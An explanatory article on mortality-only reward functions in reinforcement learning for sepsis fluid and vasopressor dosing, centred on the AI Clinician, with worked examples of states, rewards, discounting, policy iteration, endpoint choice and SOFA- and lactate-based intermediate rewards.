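# Mortality-only reward functions in reinforcement learning for clinical treatment

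## Sepsis treatment and reinforcement learning: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards which action to take in each situation. Researchers have applied it to the treatment of seriously ill patients by training programs on hospital records. Many of them used a mortality-only reward function, which depends only on whether the patient survives. The program receives points if the patient is alive at a set time, such as hospital discharge or day 90, and nothing (or a penalty) if the patient has died. The best-known system trained this way is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018 and which recommends doses of two treatments for sepsis. Much of the later work addressed the same disease and the same two treatments.

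### Sepsis and the dosing decision

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction that arises when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. In the United Kingdom it affected about 250,000 people a year before the Covid-19 pandemic and killed 48,000 of them, according to Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, the registration of a planned bedside study. Treatment starts with antibiotics and the removal of any removable source of the infection, such as an abscess. In many patients the blood vessels widen and leak, blood pressure falls, and the organs receive too little blood.

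Septic shock is the most dangerous form of sepsis. Blood pressure stays low even after the patient receives fluid, and lactate, which builds up when tissues run short of oxygen, rises in the blood. For example, in *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock*, Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) enrolled patients with lactate above 2 mmol per litre whose systolic pressure was below 90 mm Hg, or whose mean arterial pressure was below 65 mm Hg, after at least a litre of fluid.

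Clinicians restore circulation mainly with intravenous fluid, which increases blood volume, and a vasopressor, usually norepinephrine, which narrows the blood vessels and so raises blood pressure. They have to decide when to start the vasopressor, choose a dose of each, and revise both doses every few hours as the patient responds.

Fluids and vasopressors can both do harm if the dose is too low or too high. Too little fluid leaves the organs short of blood, while too much can leak into the lungs and other tissues, making it harder for oxygen to reach the organs. Clinicians may later have to remove the excess with diuretics. Too little vasopressor leaves blood pressure too low for the kidneys and brain, while too much can cut off blood to the fingers or gut and strain the heart. Blood pressure alone is a poor guide to treatment because a vasopressor can bring it to an acceptable level in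 a patient who still lacks fluid. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) warned in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that a program rewarded only for reaching blood pressure targets might do long-term harm by giving too much vasopressor.

### What the trials have settled

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which issues the main international guidelines, recommends at least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight (2.1 litres for a 70 kg person) within three hours of recognising low blood pressure. This is a weak recommendation, and Peake and colleagues point out that the guideline makes no specific recommendation on when to start vasopressors.

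Their own trial, ARISE FLUIDS, addressed both questions. They randomised 1,000 patients at 51 sites in three countries to restricted fluid with an early vasopressor, or to more fluid with a later one. Over the next 24 hours, the groups received medians of 1,140 ml and 2,248 ml. By day 90, patients in both groups had spent a median of 76 days alive and out of hospital, with anyone who died counted as zero days. The one clear difference in adverse events was fluid in the lungs, which occurred in 5.0% of patients given more fluid and 0.6% of those given less. Both groups had already received about 1.5 litres before randomisation, so the result applies mainly to fluid given after the first litre or so.

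Earlier trials by Meyhoff and colleagues in intensive care and by Shapiro and colleagues in emergency departments had the same mortality result, according to a review by Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*. The review also describes a trial in African hospitals with fewer resources, where aggressive fluid treatment was associated with worse breathing and more deaths. ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, reported in *Personalized Hemodynamic Resuscitation Targeting Capillary Refill Time in Early Septic Shock*, had a more encouraging result. At 86 centres in 19 countries, clinicians following the personalised protocol tested whether a patient's circulation responded to fluid before giving more. Their patients needed organ support for a shorter time and received less fluid.

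Average outcomes could be equal in trials like ARISE FLUIDS because the choice between fluid and vasopressor matters little within the range clinicians consider reasonable, or because more fluid helps some patients and harms others, and the effects cancel. The case for a program that recommends doses for individual patients rests on the second explanation, which the trials have neither established nor ruled out. *Meta-analysis of Two Decades of Sepsis Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), a conference abstract, describes largely neutral mortality results across the major adult trials, not only those of fluids.

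### The SOFA score and the record databases

Clinicians use the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) to summarise how ill such a patient is. It rates six systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys) from 0 to 4 each, for a total of 0 to 24, where higher is worse. The current definition of sepsis requires a rise of at least two points due to infection. The points for circulation depend partly on the vasopressor dose, so a clinician who raises the dose can also raise the score, which matters when the score is used to build a reward.

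Three American databases supply most of the records. MIMIC-III covers about 43,000 critical-care patients treated at one Boston hospital from 2001 to 2012 (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020, *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*). Its successor, MIMIC-IV, adds later patients from the same hospital. The eICU database covers more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions to over 200 institutions in 2014 and 2015 (glossary, *ABC’S of AI*). All three hold vital signs, laboratory results, treatments and outcomes without patients' names. A common design is to train on a MIMIC database and check the result on eICU, as *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) did for steroid doses. MIMIC-III is still in use, although its last patients were admitted in 2012. *Evaluable Language-Model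 Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested a new dosing system on it in November 2026.

### One patient in three steps

So that a program can learn from such records, researchers divide each stay into equal steps, usually of four hours. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists thirteen earlier sepsis studies, eleven of which used four-hour steps, a practice that began with the AI Clinician. The patient in the following example is invented, but the dose levels and the reward come from Sun and Tang. She is 70 and has pneumonia.

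| Step | State (a few of its measurements) | Treatment over the next four hours | Action (fluid level, vasopressor level) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mean pressure 58, lactate 4.2, SOFA 9 | 1,200 ml; norepinephrine up to 0.10 µg/kg/min | (3, 2) | 0 |
| 2 | Mean pressure 66, lactate 3.0, SOFA 9 | 600 ml; up to 0.15 | (2, 2) | 0 |
| 3 | Mean pressure 74, lactate 1.9, SOFA 7 | 200 ml; up to 0.05 | (1, 1) | 100 (she survives) |

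The **state** *s* is the program's description of the patient at the start of a step. Sun and Tang built theirs from 38 features, including age, vital signs and laboratory results, and from the course of the stay so far. In the standard model, a Markov decision process, the state must contain everything about the past that helps predict what happens next. If it leaves out relevant information that the clinician noticed at the bedside, the model is wrong to that extent.

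An **action** *a* is the treatment for one step. Sun and Tang divide fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each, from none (0) to the highest (4), which gives 25 possible actions. For a four-hour step, fluid level 3 means at least one litre and less than two, and vasopressor level 2 means a maximum rate from 0.08 up to 0.20 µg/kg/min. Four-hour steps are coarse, so a patient whose blood pressure collapsed and recovered within one may look stable. Sun and Tang obtained their best overall results with steps of one and two hours.

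A **policy** is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. Clinicians' habits, as far as they can be inferred from the records, are also a policy, and the learner tries to find a better one.

The **reward** is the number that the learner receives after each step. Here it is 100 if the patient survives and 0 at every other point. The patient's blood pressure improved between the first step and the second, and this earned nothing. A **discount factor**, written γ, makes later rewards count for less: a reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. Sun and Tang set γ at 0.99 for learning. Seen from the first step, then, this patient's survival is worth

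0 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.99² × 100 = 98.01.

Real stays are longer. The study's records cover up to 80 hours, or twenty steps, over which the 100 points shrink to about 83.

The **action value** *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the discounted total that the learner expects if the patient is in state *s*, receives action *a* now, and receives whatever the policy names from then on:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …].

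The E is an average over all the courses the illness might take. Suppose that 80% of patients in this woman's first state would survive after action (3, 2), and 84% after (1, 3), which has less fluid and more vasopressor. If every course lasted three steps, the two action values would be 78.4 and 82.3, and the learner would recommend (1, 3). With γ at 1, *Q* would be the chance of survival multiplied by 100, which makes a survival reward easy to interpret. The recommendation depends on a difference of four percentage points in survival, which must be estimated.

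### Why the learning has to be offline

Nearly all reinforcement learning work in intensive care is offline, meaning that the program learns from past records and never chooses a treatment for anyone. A program can learn a board game by playing millions of games and losing most of them, but it can't be allowed to try doses on people in septic shock to see who dies. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes testing an unproven policy on patients as infeasible or even unethical.

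However, each record contains only one course of treatment and its outcome. The woman in the table received 1,200 ml and lived, but nobody knows what would have happened with 400 ml. The learner has to estimate that from other patients in similar states who did receive less. When there are few such patients, the estimate becomes an extrapolation, and Riachi and colleagues describe a known tendency of learners to overestimate the value of treatments that the records do not contain. Since a policy picks the action with the highest estimated value, it tends to pick these overestimated treatments. Researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a finished policy, because they have to estimate its results from patients whom clinicians treated in their own way. This is called off-policy evaluation.

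### Treatment limits, withdrawal and comfort care

Some patients in the records died after a decision to stop trying to keep them alive. A treatment limit is a recorded decision not to give certain treatments. The most familiar is an order not to attempt resuscitation if the heart stops. Others rule out a breathing machine or vasopressors ("not for vasopressors" in the Imperial College registration). British clinicians call this a ceiling of care. Clinicians may set a limit because the patient does not want the treatment, or because they think it would not work or would do more harm than good. A patient with a treatment limit may still receive antibiotics, fluid and many other treatments, and may well go home.

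Withdrawal of treatment goes further, in that clinicians stop life-sustaining treatment that has already begun. They may turn off the vasopressor or remove the breathing tube, for instance, usually after talking with the patient or the family. The patient then receives comfort care, which includes medicines for pain, breathlessness and distress, and time with relatives. Death often follows within hours or days, and everyone expects it. A mortality-only reward scores this death the same as that of a patient whom staff were trying to save until the last minute.

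### Clinical use in 2026

Liu and colleagues found 21 papers on reinforcement learning in critical care published between 2010 and October 2019, 17 of them from the final three years. For *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?*, Otten, Jagesar and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2022 and found 36. All 36 relied on retrospective data and reported that the program outperformed clinicians, and such uniform success is some reason to doubt the evaluations. Otten and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be high in every paper, mainly because of how the researchers had evaluated their policies, and found none that had improved outcomes for actual patients.

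Little had changed by May 2026, when Nguyen and colleagues named the absence of prospective randomised trials as a major barrier to the use of "AI clinicians". *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) identifies ten randomised trials of other software, with about 100,000 patients in total. Mortality fell in two of them, which tested a sepsis prediction model and an early-warning system. Both systems alert staff that a patient is in danger and leave treatment decisions to them.

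AI of any kind is rarely used routinely in intensive care. Of the 1,263 studies in the 2025 review *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, 25 (2%) had reached clinical integration. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, an overview of 34 systematic reviews, likewise found no support for routine, embedded decision support.

The AI Clinician has come closer to clinical use than most dosing systems. In a first study, off-duty intensive-care doctors examined its recommendations on batches of patient data, so none could reach a patient. A second study, XP2, would test whether it is feasible to run the system in real time on bedside computers in four London units, with an estimated 64 participants. Its registration lists it as "not yet enrolling". Imperial College London plans a large randomised trial only after XP2.

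## How a survival reward becomes a recommended dose

The finished AI Clinician is essentially a table with 750 rows, one for each kind of patient state. Each row lists one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. To make a recommendation, the software finds the row closest to the patient's latest measurements and reads off the doses. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues filled in the table from hospital records and described the method in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). The only information the learner received about results was whether each patient was alive 90 days after admission.

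### From hospital records to 750 states

The team developed the system on 17,083 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III of adults who met the current definition of sepsis. They excluded patients whose treatment clinicians appeared to have withdrawn, and some smaller groups, such as patients with no record of fluid intake. The remaining patients had a mean SOFA score of 7.2 at the start. During the recorded period, 55% needed a breathing machine and 35% received a vasopressor, and 18.9% died within 90 days. The team trained candidate models on four fifths of the admissions and used the rest to choose between them. For the final test, they used 79,073 admissions from the eICU Research Institute database, the larger private collection behind the public eICU database. They could use only 128 of its 459 units because the others had not recorded fluids and vasopressors often enough.

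Each MIMIC-III record starts up to 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis and ends up to 48 hours after it, giving at most eighteen four-hour steps. For every step the team extracted 48 variables, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, and the fluid and vasopressor already given. They averaged repeated measurements such as heart rate and added up quantities such as urine output. When a value was missing, they carried the last one forward for a limited time, then filled the remaining gaps from patients with similar measurements.

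These numbers place each step of each stay at a point in a 48-dimensional space. The team grouped the points using k-means clustering, which starts with 750 centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the centres settle. Each group became a state, and the team added two end states, death and survival. The model treats patients in the same group as identical.

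The team chose 750 states as a compromise. Far fewer would group together patients who need different care, and the team judged that more than 1,000 would leave many states with too few examples. Even with 750, the data are thin. The training set held 13,666 admissions of about 14 steps each, for a total of nearly 200,000 steps, or about 260 per state. If clinicians had used all 25 treatments equally often, each would appear about ten times per state, but they used some constantly and others hardly at all.

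### Twenty-five treatments

Each drug has five dose levels, the lowest of which is zero. To set the other four, the team divided the nonzero doses that clinicians had given into four groups with the same number of doses in each. The nonzero fluid levels begin at 1, 50, 180 and 530 ml per four hours. The nonzero vasopressor levels begin at 0.001, 0.08, 0.22 and 0.45 µg/kg/min, with other vasopressors converted to equivalent amounts of norepinephrine. When the policy picks a level, the software recommends the median dose within that level.

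The AI Clinician's highest fluid level covers a wide range of doses. The woman in the earlier example received 1,200 ml in her first step and 600 ml in her second. Both amounts fall in that level, so the model treats them as the same choice and cannot learn whether one is better than the other.

The boundaries also reflect how one hospital's clinicians dosed their patients. Sun and Tang replaced them with clinically chosen boundaries, such as 500 ml and one litre. In their November 2026 system, Pei and colleagues kept the four-hour grid and the five levels but fitted new boundaries to their own training data, with those for fluid at roughly 65, 293 and 626.

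### Counting what happened next

The learner also needs estimates of where each treatment tends to lead. For each combination of state and treatment, the team counted how often patients were in each possible state four hours later and turned the counts into probabilities.

Suppose clinicians gave treatment X 100 times to patients in a state of shock (A). Four hours later, 50 of the patients were in a more stable state (B), 30 were still in A, and 20 had died. Clinicians gave treatment Y only 20 times, and four hours later 12 patients were in B, five were still in A, and three had died. (The numbers are invented, and the death rates are unrealistically high to make the arithmetic easy to follow.) In the model, X therefore leads to B with probability 0.5 and to death with probability 0.2, while Y leads to B with probability 0.6 and to death with probability 0.15. Because the model is a Markov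 decision process, these probabilities are the same for a patient who has just arrived in A and one who has been there for two days.

Small counts of this kind are unreliable, so the team removed transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They presented this as a safety measure because it limits the policy to treatments that clinicians used with some frequency. Replying to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) reported that clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, clinicians chose it at most 5% of the time, which is 13 or fewer examples in an average state of 260 steps.

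The reply also described a test of the transition counts, in which the team simulated 2.5 million patient courses under the clinicians' own policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data, and the simulated courses averaged 14.51 steps, against 14.42. This is good evidence that grouping patients into 750 states did not distort the average course of the illness, but much weaker evidence about other ways of dosing, because the simulation followed the same policy that had produced the counts.

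### The reward and the Bellman equation

The reward is +100 on entering the survival state, −100 on entering the death state, and zero at every other step. A patient who left hospital alive but died on day 60 counts as a death.

To choose a treatment in the middle of an illness, the learner has to carry this final number back to earlier steps. It does so with the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that may follow:

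*V*(*s*) = Σₐ π(*s*, *a*) Σₛ′ *T*(*s*′, *s*, *a*) [*R*(*s*′) + γ*V*(*s*′)]

- *V*(*s*) is the value of state *s*, meaning the total discounted reward to expect from there on.
- π(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the policy chooses treatment *a* in state *s*. The first sum runs over all 25 treatments.
- *T*(*s*′, *s*, *a*) is the probability, taken from the counts, that treatment *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. The second sum runs over all the states that may come next.
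- *R*(*s*′) is the reward for entering *s*′: 100, −100 or 0.
- γ is the discount factor, which the team set at 0.99.
- *V*(*s*′) is the value of the next state. It is zero for the two end states, where nothing more can happen.

The second sum, taken for a single treatment, is the action value *Q*(*s*, *a*). Each state has one such equation, and a computer can solve them together.

### How the policy improves

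The team used policy iteration to find the best policy. The procedure starts with a random policy, solves the Bellman equation to find the value of every state under that policy, and then assigns each state the treatment with the highest action value. It repeats the last two steps until no change of treatment improves the policy.

The invented state A shows one round. Suppose that B has a value of 80 and that the current policy gives X in A. The value of A must then satisfy

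*V*(A) = 0.5 × 0.99 × 80 + 0.3 × 0.99 × *V*(A) − 0.2 × 100,

which gives 27.9. With that number in hand, the learner tries Y for one step:

*Q*(A, Y) = 0.6 × 0.99 × 80 + 0.25 × 0.99 × 27.9 − 0.15 × 100 = 39.4.

This is higher, so the policy changes to Y. Solving the equation again under the new policy raises the value of A to 43.2. That also changes the value of every state from which patients move into A, and the next round uses these new values. In this way, a reward given only at the end affects the dose at the beginning.

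The example also shows that a few patients' outcomes can change the recommendation. Clinicians had given Y only 20 times. If two of the 12 patients who reached state B had died instead, *Q*(A, Y) would be 21.5, below the 27.9 for X, and the learner would keep X.

*ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) measured how strongly such rare treatments affect the result. It rebuilt the AI Clinician's model from MIMIC-III as a public test problem for learning algorithms, in one version with the original threshold of five occurrences and another with a threshold of 20. In the records, 77% of patients survived. Inside the model, the best policy achieved 96% survival with a threshold of five, which the paper called unreasonably high, and 88% with a threshold of 20.

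Choudhary and colleagues' explanation was that the learner had exploited treatments that were rare in a given state and had turned out well by chance. To test this, they repeatedly removed permitted treatments at random and measured the policies again. Results varied more in the version with the lower threshold, as one would expect if its best policy relied on a few lucky transitions. In the stricter version, a policy that picked treatments at random achieved 78% survival, the same as the clinicians' estimated policy. They attributed this to the removal of rare treatments and to the data, which contain few poor decisions because trained physicians made them. When random choice does as well as ordinary care in a model, a learner has little information for telling good treatments from bad, and an apparent gain of ten percentage points over ordinary care deserves suspicion.

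### What the value of a policy means

The two possible rewards give a policy's value a simple meaning if one ignores the discount. When *p* is the chance of survival, the expected reward is

100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 200*p* − 100.

A value of 100 means that everyone survives, 0 means that half do, and −100 means that nobody does. Each additional percentage point of survival raises the value by two points.

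The sign of an action value depends mainly on how ill the patient is. A poor dose for someone with a 95% chance of survival still has a value well above zero, while the best available dose for someone who is dying has a negative value. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2018 that beneficial decisions have positive values and harmful ones negative values, but only the difference in value between treatments in the same state matters for choosing between them. They also found that low-value treatments were associated with high mortality. This does not show that those treatments did harm, because very ill patients would have low values and high mortality even with the best available treatment.

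The team built 500 models, each from a different random sample and clustering of the MIMIC-III records. According to Imperial College London's *AI Clinician* code release, they chose one model by its estimated value on the records held back from training. They then tested it on the eICU records, where the estimated median value was 56.9 (interquartile range 54.7 to 58.8) for the clinicians' policy and 84.5 (84.3 to 87.7) for the AI policy.

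The clinicians' published estimate looks too low at first. The eICU records do not contain 90-day survival, so the team used in-hospital death instead for this test. In-hospital mortality was 16.4%, so the survival probability *p* was 0.836 and the formula gives 67.2, ten points above the published estimate.

Discounting accounts for most of the difference. The average MIMIC-III record in the 2019 reply had 14.42 steps, and 0.99 to the power of 14.42 is 0.865. Multiplying 67.2 by this factor gives 58.1, which is within the interquartile range of the clinicians' estimate. (The Bellman equation does not discount the reward for the first step, which gives 58.7 instead.) Discounting would explain the whole difference only if it applied over about 16.6 steps. The reply does not give the average length of the eICU records, but they are unlikely to be that much longer, because they were also limited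 to 72 hours and the median stay in intensive care was slightly shorter than in MIMIC-III, at 2.9 days against 3.1.

Sun and Tang, by comparison, dropped the discount when evaluating policies. Their reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, so a policy's value should equal the percentage of patients who survive. In their study 5.9% of patients died, and the clinicians' policy had a value of 94.09, which matches the survival rate of 94.1%.

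A smaller part of the AI Clinician's gap may come from how the values are estimated. In *py ai clinician*, a Python translation of the team's released code, the file *reinforcement_learning_mp.py* computes the two policy values. For the clinicians, the program replays recorded stays and moves each action value, which starts at zero, a tenth of the way towards the outcome that followed. Any treatment that clinicians sometimes use but that is missing from the sample stays at zero, which lowers the clinicians' average.

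The program uses a different method, weighted importance sampling, for the AI policy. This method gives most weight to patients whose clinicians treated them as the policy would have. The published figures of 56.9 and 84.5 therefore come from different estimators, and some of the difference between them may not be due to treatment.

The same arithmetic makes the AI policy's value hard to believe. The table shows the survival rate needed to produce a given value, without discounting and with discounting over 14.42 steps.

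| Survival | Value without discount | Value with discount |
|---|---|---|
| 83.6% (eICU patients) | 67.2 | 58.1 |
| 92.25% | 84.5 | 73.1 |
| 98.8% | 97.6 | 84.4 |
| 100% | 100 | 86.5 |

The estimate of 84.5 includes the discount, so for records of average length it implies that mortality fell from 16.4% to little more than 1%. Without the discount, it would imply a fall to below 8%. The patients who carried most weight in the estimate may have had shorter records, which would make the figure less extreme, but even at ten steps it would imply a mortality of about 3%. Better doses of two treatments are very unlikely to achieve that, especially since large trials of fluid and vasopressor strategies have found no difference in deaths. The team was more modest in its 2018 paper, noting that a reduction in mortality of only a small percentage would save tens of thousands of lives a year worldwide.

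### Early and late deaths

A discount factor of 0.99 has a further effect, which depends on when the final reward arrives. Seen from the first step, a death five steps later scores

−100 × 0.99⁵ = −95.1,

while a death 18 steps later, at about the limit of a 72-hour record, scores

−100 × 0.99¹⁸ = −83.5.

The penalty for the later death is 11.6 points smaller. Survival scores higher when it comes sooner, at 95.1 after five steps and 83.5 after 18. Riachi and colleagues fairly describe the discount factor as penalising late deaths almost as much as early ones, but the small difference can still lead the learner to prefer a later death.

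That preference reverses at a 50% chance of survival. For a patient with an 80% chance, the value is 57.1 if the record ends after five steps and 50.1 if it ends after 18, so the learner favours the shorter course. For a patient with a 30% chance, the values are −38.0 and −33.4, so it favours the longer one. In the sickest patients, the reward therefore slightly favours a treatment that delays the end of the record without improving survival. One extra step changes the value by at most one point, equivalent to half a percentage point of survival, so the effect could decide only between treatments that are otherwise nearly equal.

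The AI Clinician assigns its reward at the end of a patient's record, even if the patient dies later. The record covers at most 72 hours and may end because the patient left intensive care. The discount counts recorded steps, so the score does not measure how long a patient lived. If two patients both have 18 recorded steps, and one died as the record ended while the other died on day 40, both score −83.5 from the first step. A third patient, who lived longest and died on day 60, scores worse, at −95.1, because the record ended after five steps.

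A late death scores better than an early one only when death carries a penalty and rewards are discounted. Later studies avoided this effect by removing either the penalty or the discount. Sun and Tang's study scored death as zero instead of −100, which makes the timing of a death irrelevant because zero stays zero under any discount. Choudhary and colleagues set the discount factor at 1 so that survival would take priority over the speed of treatment. Without a discount, rewards of 100 and −100 lead to the same choices as rewards of 100 and 0. But in a model with unreliable counts, a policy can then keep simulated patients moving between states without penalty. With the threshold of five, the best policy led to courses averaging 24.8 steps, or 99 hours, which is longer than any of the AI Clinician's training records.

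Shorter time steps also shrink the survival reward more over the same number of hours, unless the researchers adjust the discount factor. Sun and Tang kept the factor at 0.99 for steps of one, two, four and eight hours. Over an 80-hour record, a survival reward of 100 shrinks to about 90 with eight-hour steps and about 45 with one-hour steps.

### Why the team chose 90-day survival

Komorowski and colleagues chose survival at 90 days "as this is what matters to patients", they explained in their 2019 reply to critics who had argued for closer attention to short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure. They wrote that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets in sepsis, and that patients probably need individual targets that change over time. They also cited trials in which treatment aimed at better blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels could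 lead to worse long-term survival. Clinicians see the same problem with repeated doses of fluid, which improve the readings but may later harm the organs. The team saw the ability to learn from a distant outcome as the main attraction of reinforcement learning.

Their argument against short-term targets is good, and Riachi and colleagues agree that a reward with two outcomes is simpler and harder to specify wrongly than one based on the SOFA score. But the argument does not show that a learner can infer from 90-day survival which doses helped. The training set contained 13,666 final rewards, including 2,635 penalties, from which the learner had to estimate values for up to 18,750 combinations of state and treatment. Riachi and colleagues point out that such sparse rewards make learning less efficient and the estimated values less stable. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based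 Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, likewise describe the outcomes that matter clinically as sparse, delayed and difficult to specify.

A robust patient may survive poor treatment, and a very sick one may die despite excellent care. The learner attributes the outcome to every dose along the way, which can lead to what *medR* (2026), a paper on reward design, calls "superstitious learning." These errors would average out over enough similar patients if those who received different doses were otherwise alike, but they often will not with only ten or so examples of a treatment in a given state.

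The university's announcement, Wighton's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, was more confident than this evidence allowed. It said that the AI Clinician had worked out "the best strategy of keeping a patient alive" and that the team hoped to commercialise the technology. It also reported that the system matched or beat doctors' decisions 98% of the time, without explaining how this was measured. The scientific paper was more careful and called for prospective trials. In the 2019 reply, the team described their work as a "proof-of-concept" and the system as "nowhere near ready as a medical device", and accepted that this first model could have learned some incorrect decisions.

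## When death is counted, and what is added to the reward

A mortality-only reward depends on when researchers check whether the patient is alive. They have used the end of the intensive-care stay, the end of the hospital stay and day 90, and the choice can reverse a patient's reward. The patients in this table are invented, but the reward values are from the AI Clinician.

| Patient | Intensive-care discharge | Hospital discharge | Day 90 |
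|---|---|---|---|
| Dies in intensive care on day 4 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Moves to a ward on day 6 and dies there on day 15 | +100 | −100 | −100 |
| Goes home on day 20 and dies on day 70 | +100 | +100 | −100 |
| Moves to a ward on day 30 and dies there on day 110 | +100 | −100 | +100 |

Death in intensive care is the outcome closest to the dosing decisions, but it leaves out patients who die on an ordinary ward a week later. Death in hospital includes them, but it depends on where a hospital sends its patients, since someone who moves to a nursing home or hospice and dies there counts as a survivor. Death within 90 days avoids that problem, but it also includes deaths from cancer or a fall, which no dose in the first three days could have prevented. To use it, researchers also need dates of death from outside the hospital.

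Many deaths occur between these endpoints. In the AI Clinician's MIMIC-III records, 18.9% of patients died within 90 days. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) used 17,898 patients from the same database, with in-hospital death as the outcome, and 12.9% died. The two studies excluded slightly different patients, but the gap suggests that nearly a third of the deaths by day 90 happened after the patient left hospital.

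Researchers often have to use whatever endpoint a database records, as the AI Clinician's team did for its final test. Sometimes the endpoint is unclear. Raghu and colleagues, for example, named in-hospital death as the outcome of interest, but their appendix bases the final reward on whether the patient survived the intensive-care stay.

*medR* uses death before intensive-care discharge as its endpoint, arguing that a learner should be judged only on outcomes it can control. A learner penalised for a death 60 days after discharge might wrongly learn that stabilising and discharging patients is a poor strategy. Late deaths from unrelated causes do add noise, but others may result from early treatment, for example when too much fluid permanently damages organs. An intensive-care endpoint would record those patients as successes.

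### Learning from one outcome per patient

Whichever endpoint researchers choose, each patient supplies one final reward for a dozen or more decisions. In the earlier example, survival was 80% after one treatment and 84% after the other. A trial would need about 1,440 patients per treatment to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The AI Clinician had, on average, only about ten examples of a treatment in a given state. The learner can also use information from neighbouring states through its transition counts, but it still has little data to learn from.

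Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, said they added an intermediate reward to give the learner more frequent feedback. Their data covered 15,415 patients and over 186,000 transitions between four-hour steps. Rewarding every transition, rather than only each patient's final outcome, gives the learner about twelve times as many rewards, each directly after the treatment it is used to evaluate.

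### Rewarding changes in SOFA and lactate

Raghu and colleagues built their intermediate reward from the SOFA score and blood lactate:

*r* = −0.025 × 1[SOFA′ = SOFA and SOFA′ > 0] − 0.125 × (SOFA′ − SOFA) − 2 × tanh(lactate′ − lactate)

The prime marks the value at the next step. 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the reward falls by 0.025 when a patient's organs stay equally impaired. Each point of improvement in SOFA adds 0.125. The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so a change in lactate moves the reward by at most 2. At the end, survival adds 15 and death subtracts 15.

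The 70-year-old woman with pneumonia earned nothing under the survival reward when her lactate fell from 4.2 to 3.0 and her SOFA score stayed at 9. Here she earns

−0.025 − 2 × tanh(−1.2) = 1.64.

Over the next step her lactate falls to 1.9 and her SOFA score to 7, which gives a reward of 1.85. The team kept these rewards small so that they would not outweigh the final 15.

Lactate affects this reward far more than organ failure does. A fall of 1 mmol per litre earns 1.52, as much as a 12-point improvement in SOFA, which is half the scale. Raghu and colleagues explained why they capped the lactate term but gave no clinical reason for this weighting, saying only that they had tried several sets of constants.

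The SOFA term has a different weakness, because its circulation points depend on the vasopressor dose. Raising norepinephrine from 0.10 to 0.15 µg/kg/min adds a point, and stopping it can remove up to four. A policy can therefore improve the score by lowering the dose, at least until blood pressure falls. Each point is worth only 0.125 in Raghu and colleagues' formula, but the problem is larger when the whole reward comes from SOFA, as in *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026). That paper acknowledges that its score depends on the treatment as well as the patient.

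Raghu and colleagues' policy also gave the sickest patients less treatment than clinicians did, which the team attributed to a shortage of such patients in the data. Riachi and colleagues report another explanation: severely ill patients earn low rewards even when clinicians treat them vigorously, and the records contain hardly any untreated ones whose worse results would show that treatment helped. They attribute the low rewards to the penalty on high SOFA scores. But the printed formula deducts 0.025 for an unchanged score whether it is 2 or 20. Death is much more common among the sickest patients, so the 15-point penalty for it probably contributes more to their low rewards, and a mortality-only reward would have the same problem.

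The formula is still in use. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) adopts its terms, including the 15 points for survival or death, and adds a penalty of 10 for violating sepsis guidelines.

### Rewarding a fall in predicted risk

Peng and colleagues left the choice of measurements to a statistical model. They trained a small neural network to predict the probability of death, *f*, from a patient's current measurements, and rewarded any fall in the log-odds of death:

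*r* = log[*f* / (1 − *f*)] − log[*f*′ / (1 − *f*′)]

The odds of death are the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving. The team took the logarithm of these odds because the predicted probabilities varied over a fairly small range. The resulting rewards lay between −3 and 3.

This choice affects which improvements count most. A fall in the risk of death from 30% to 20% earns a reward of 0.54, while a fall from 10% to 5% earns 0.75. Among 100 patients, the first would prevent ten deaths and the second five, yet the second earns the higher reward. A learner that maximises this reward may therefore make different choices from one that maximises the number of survivors.

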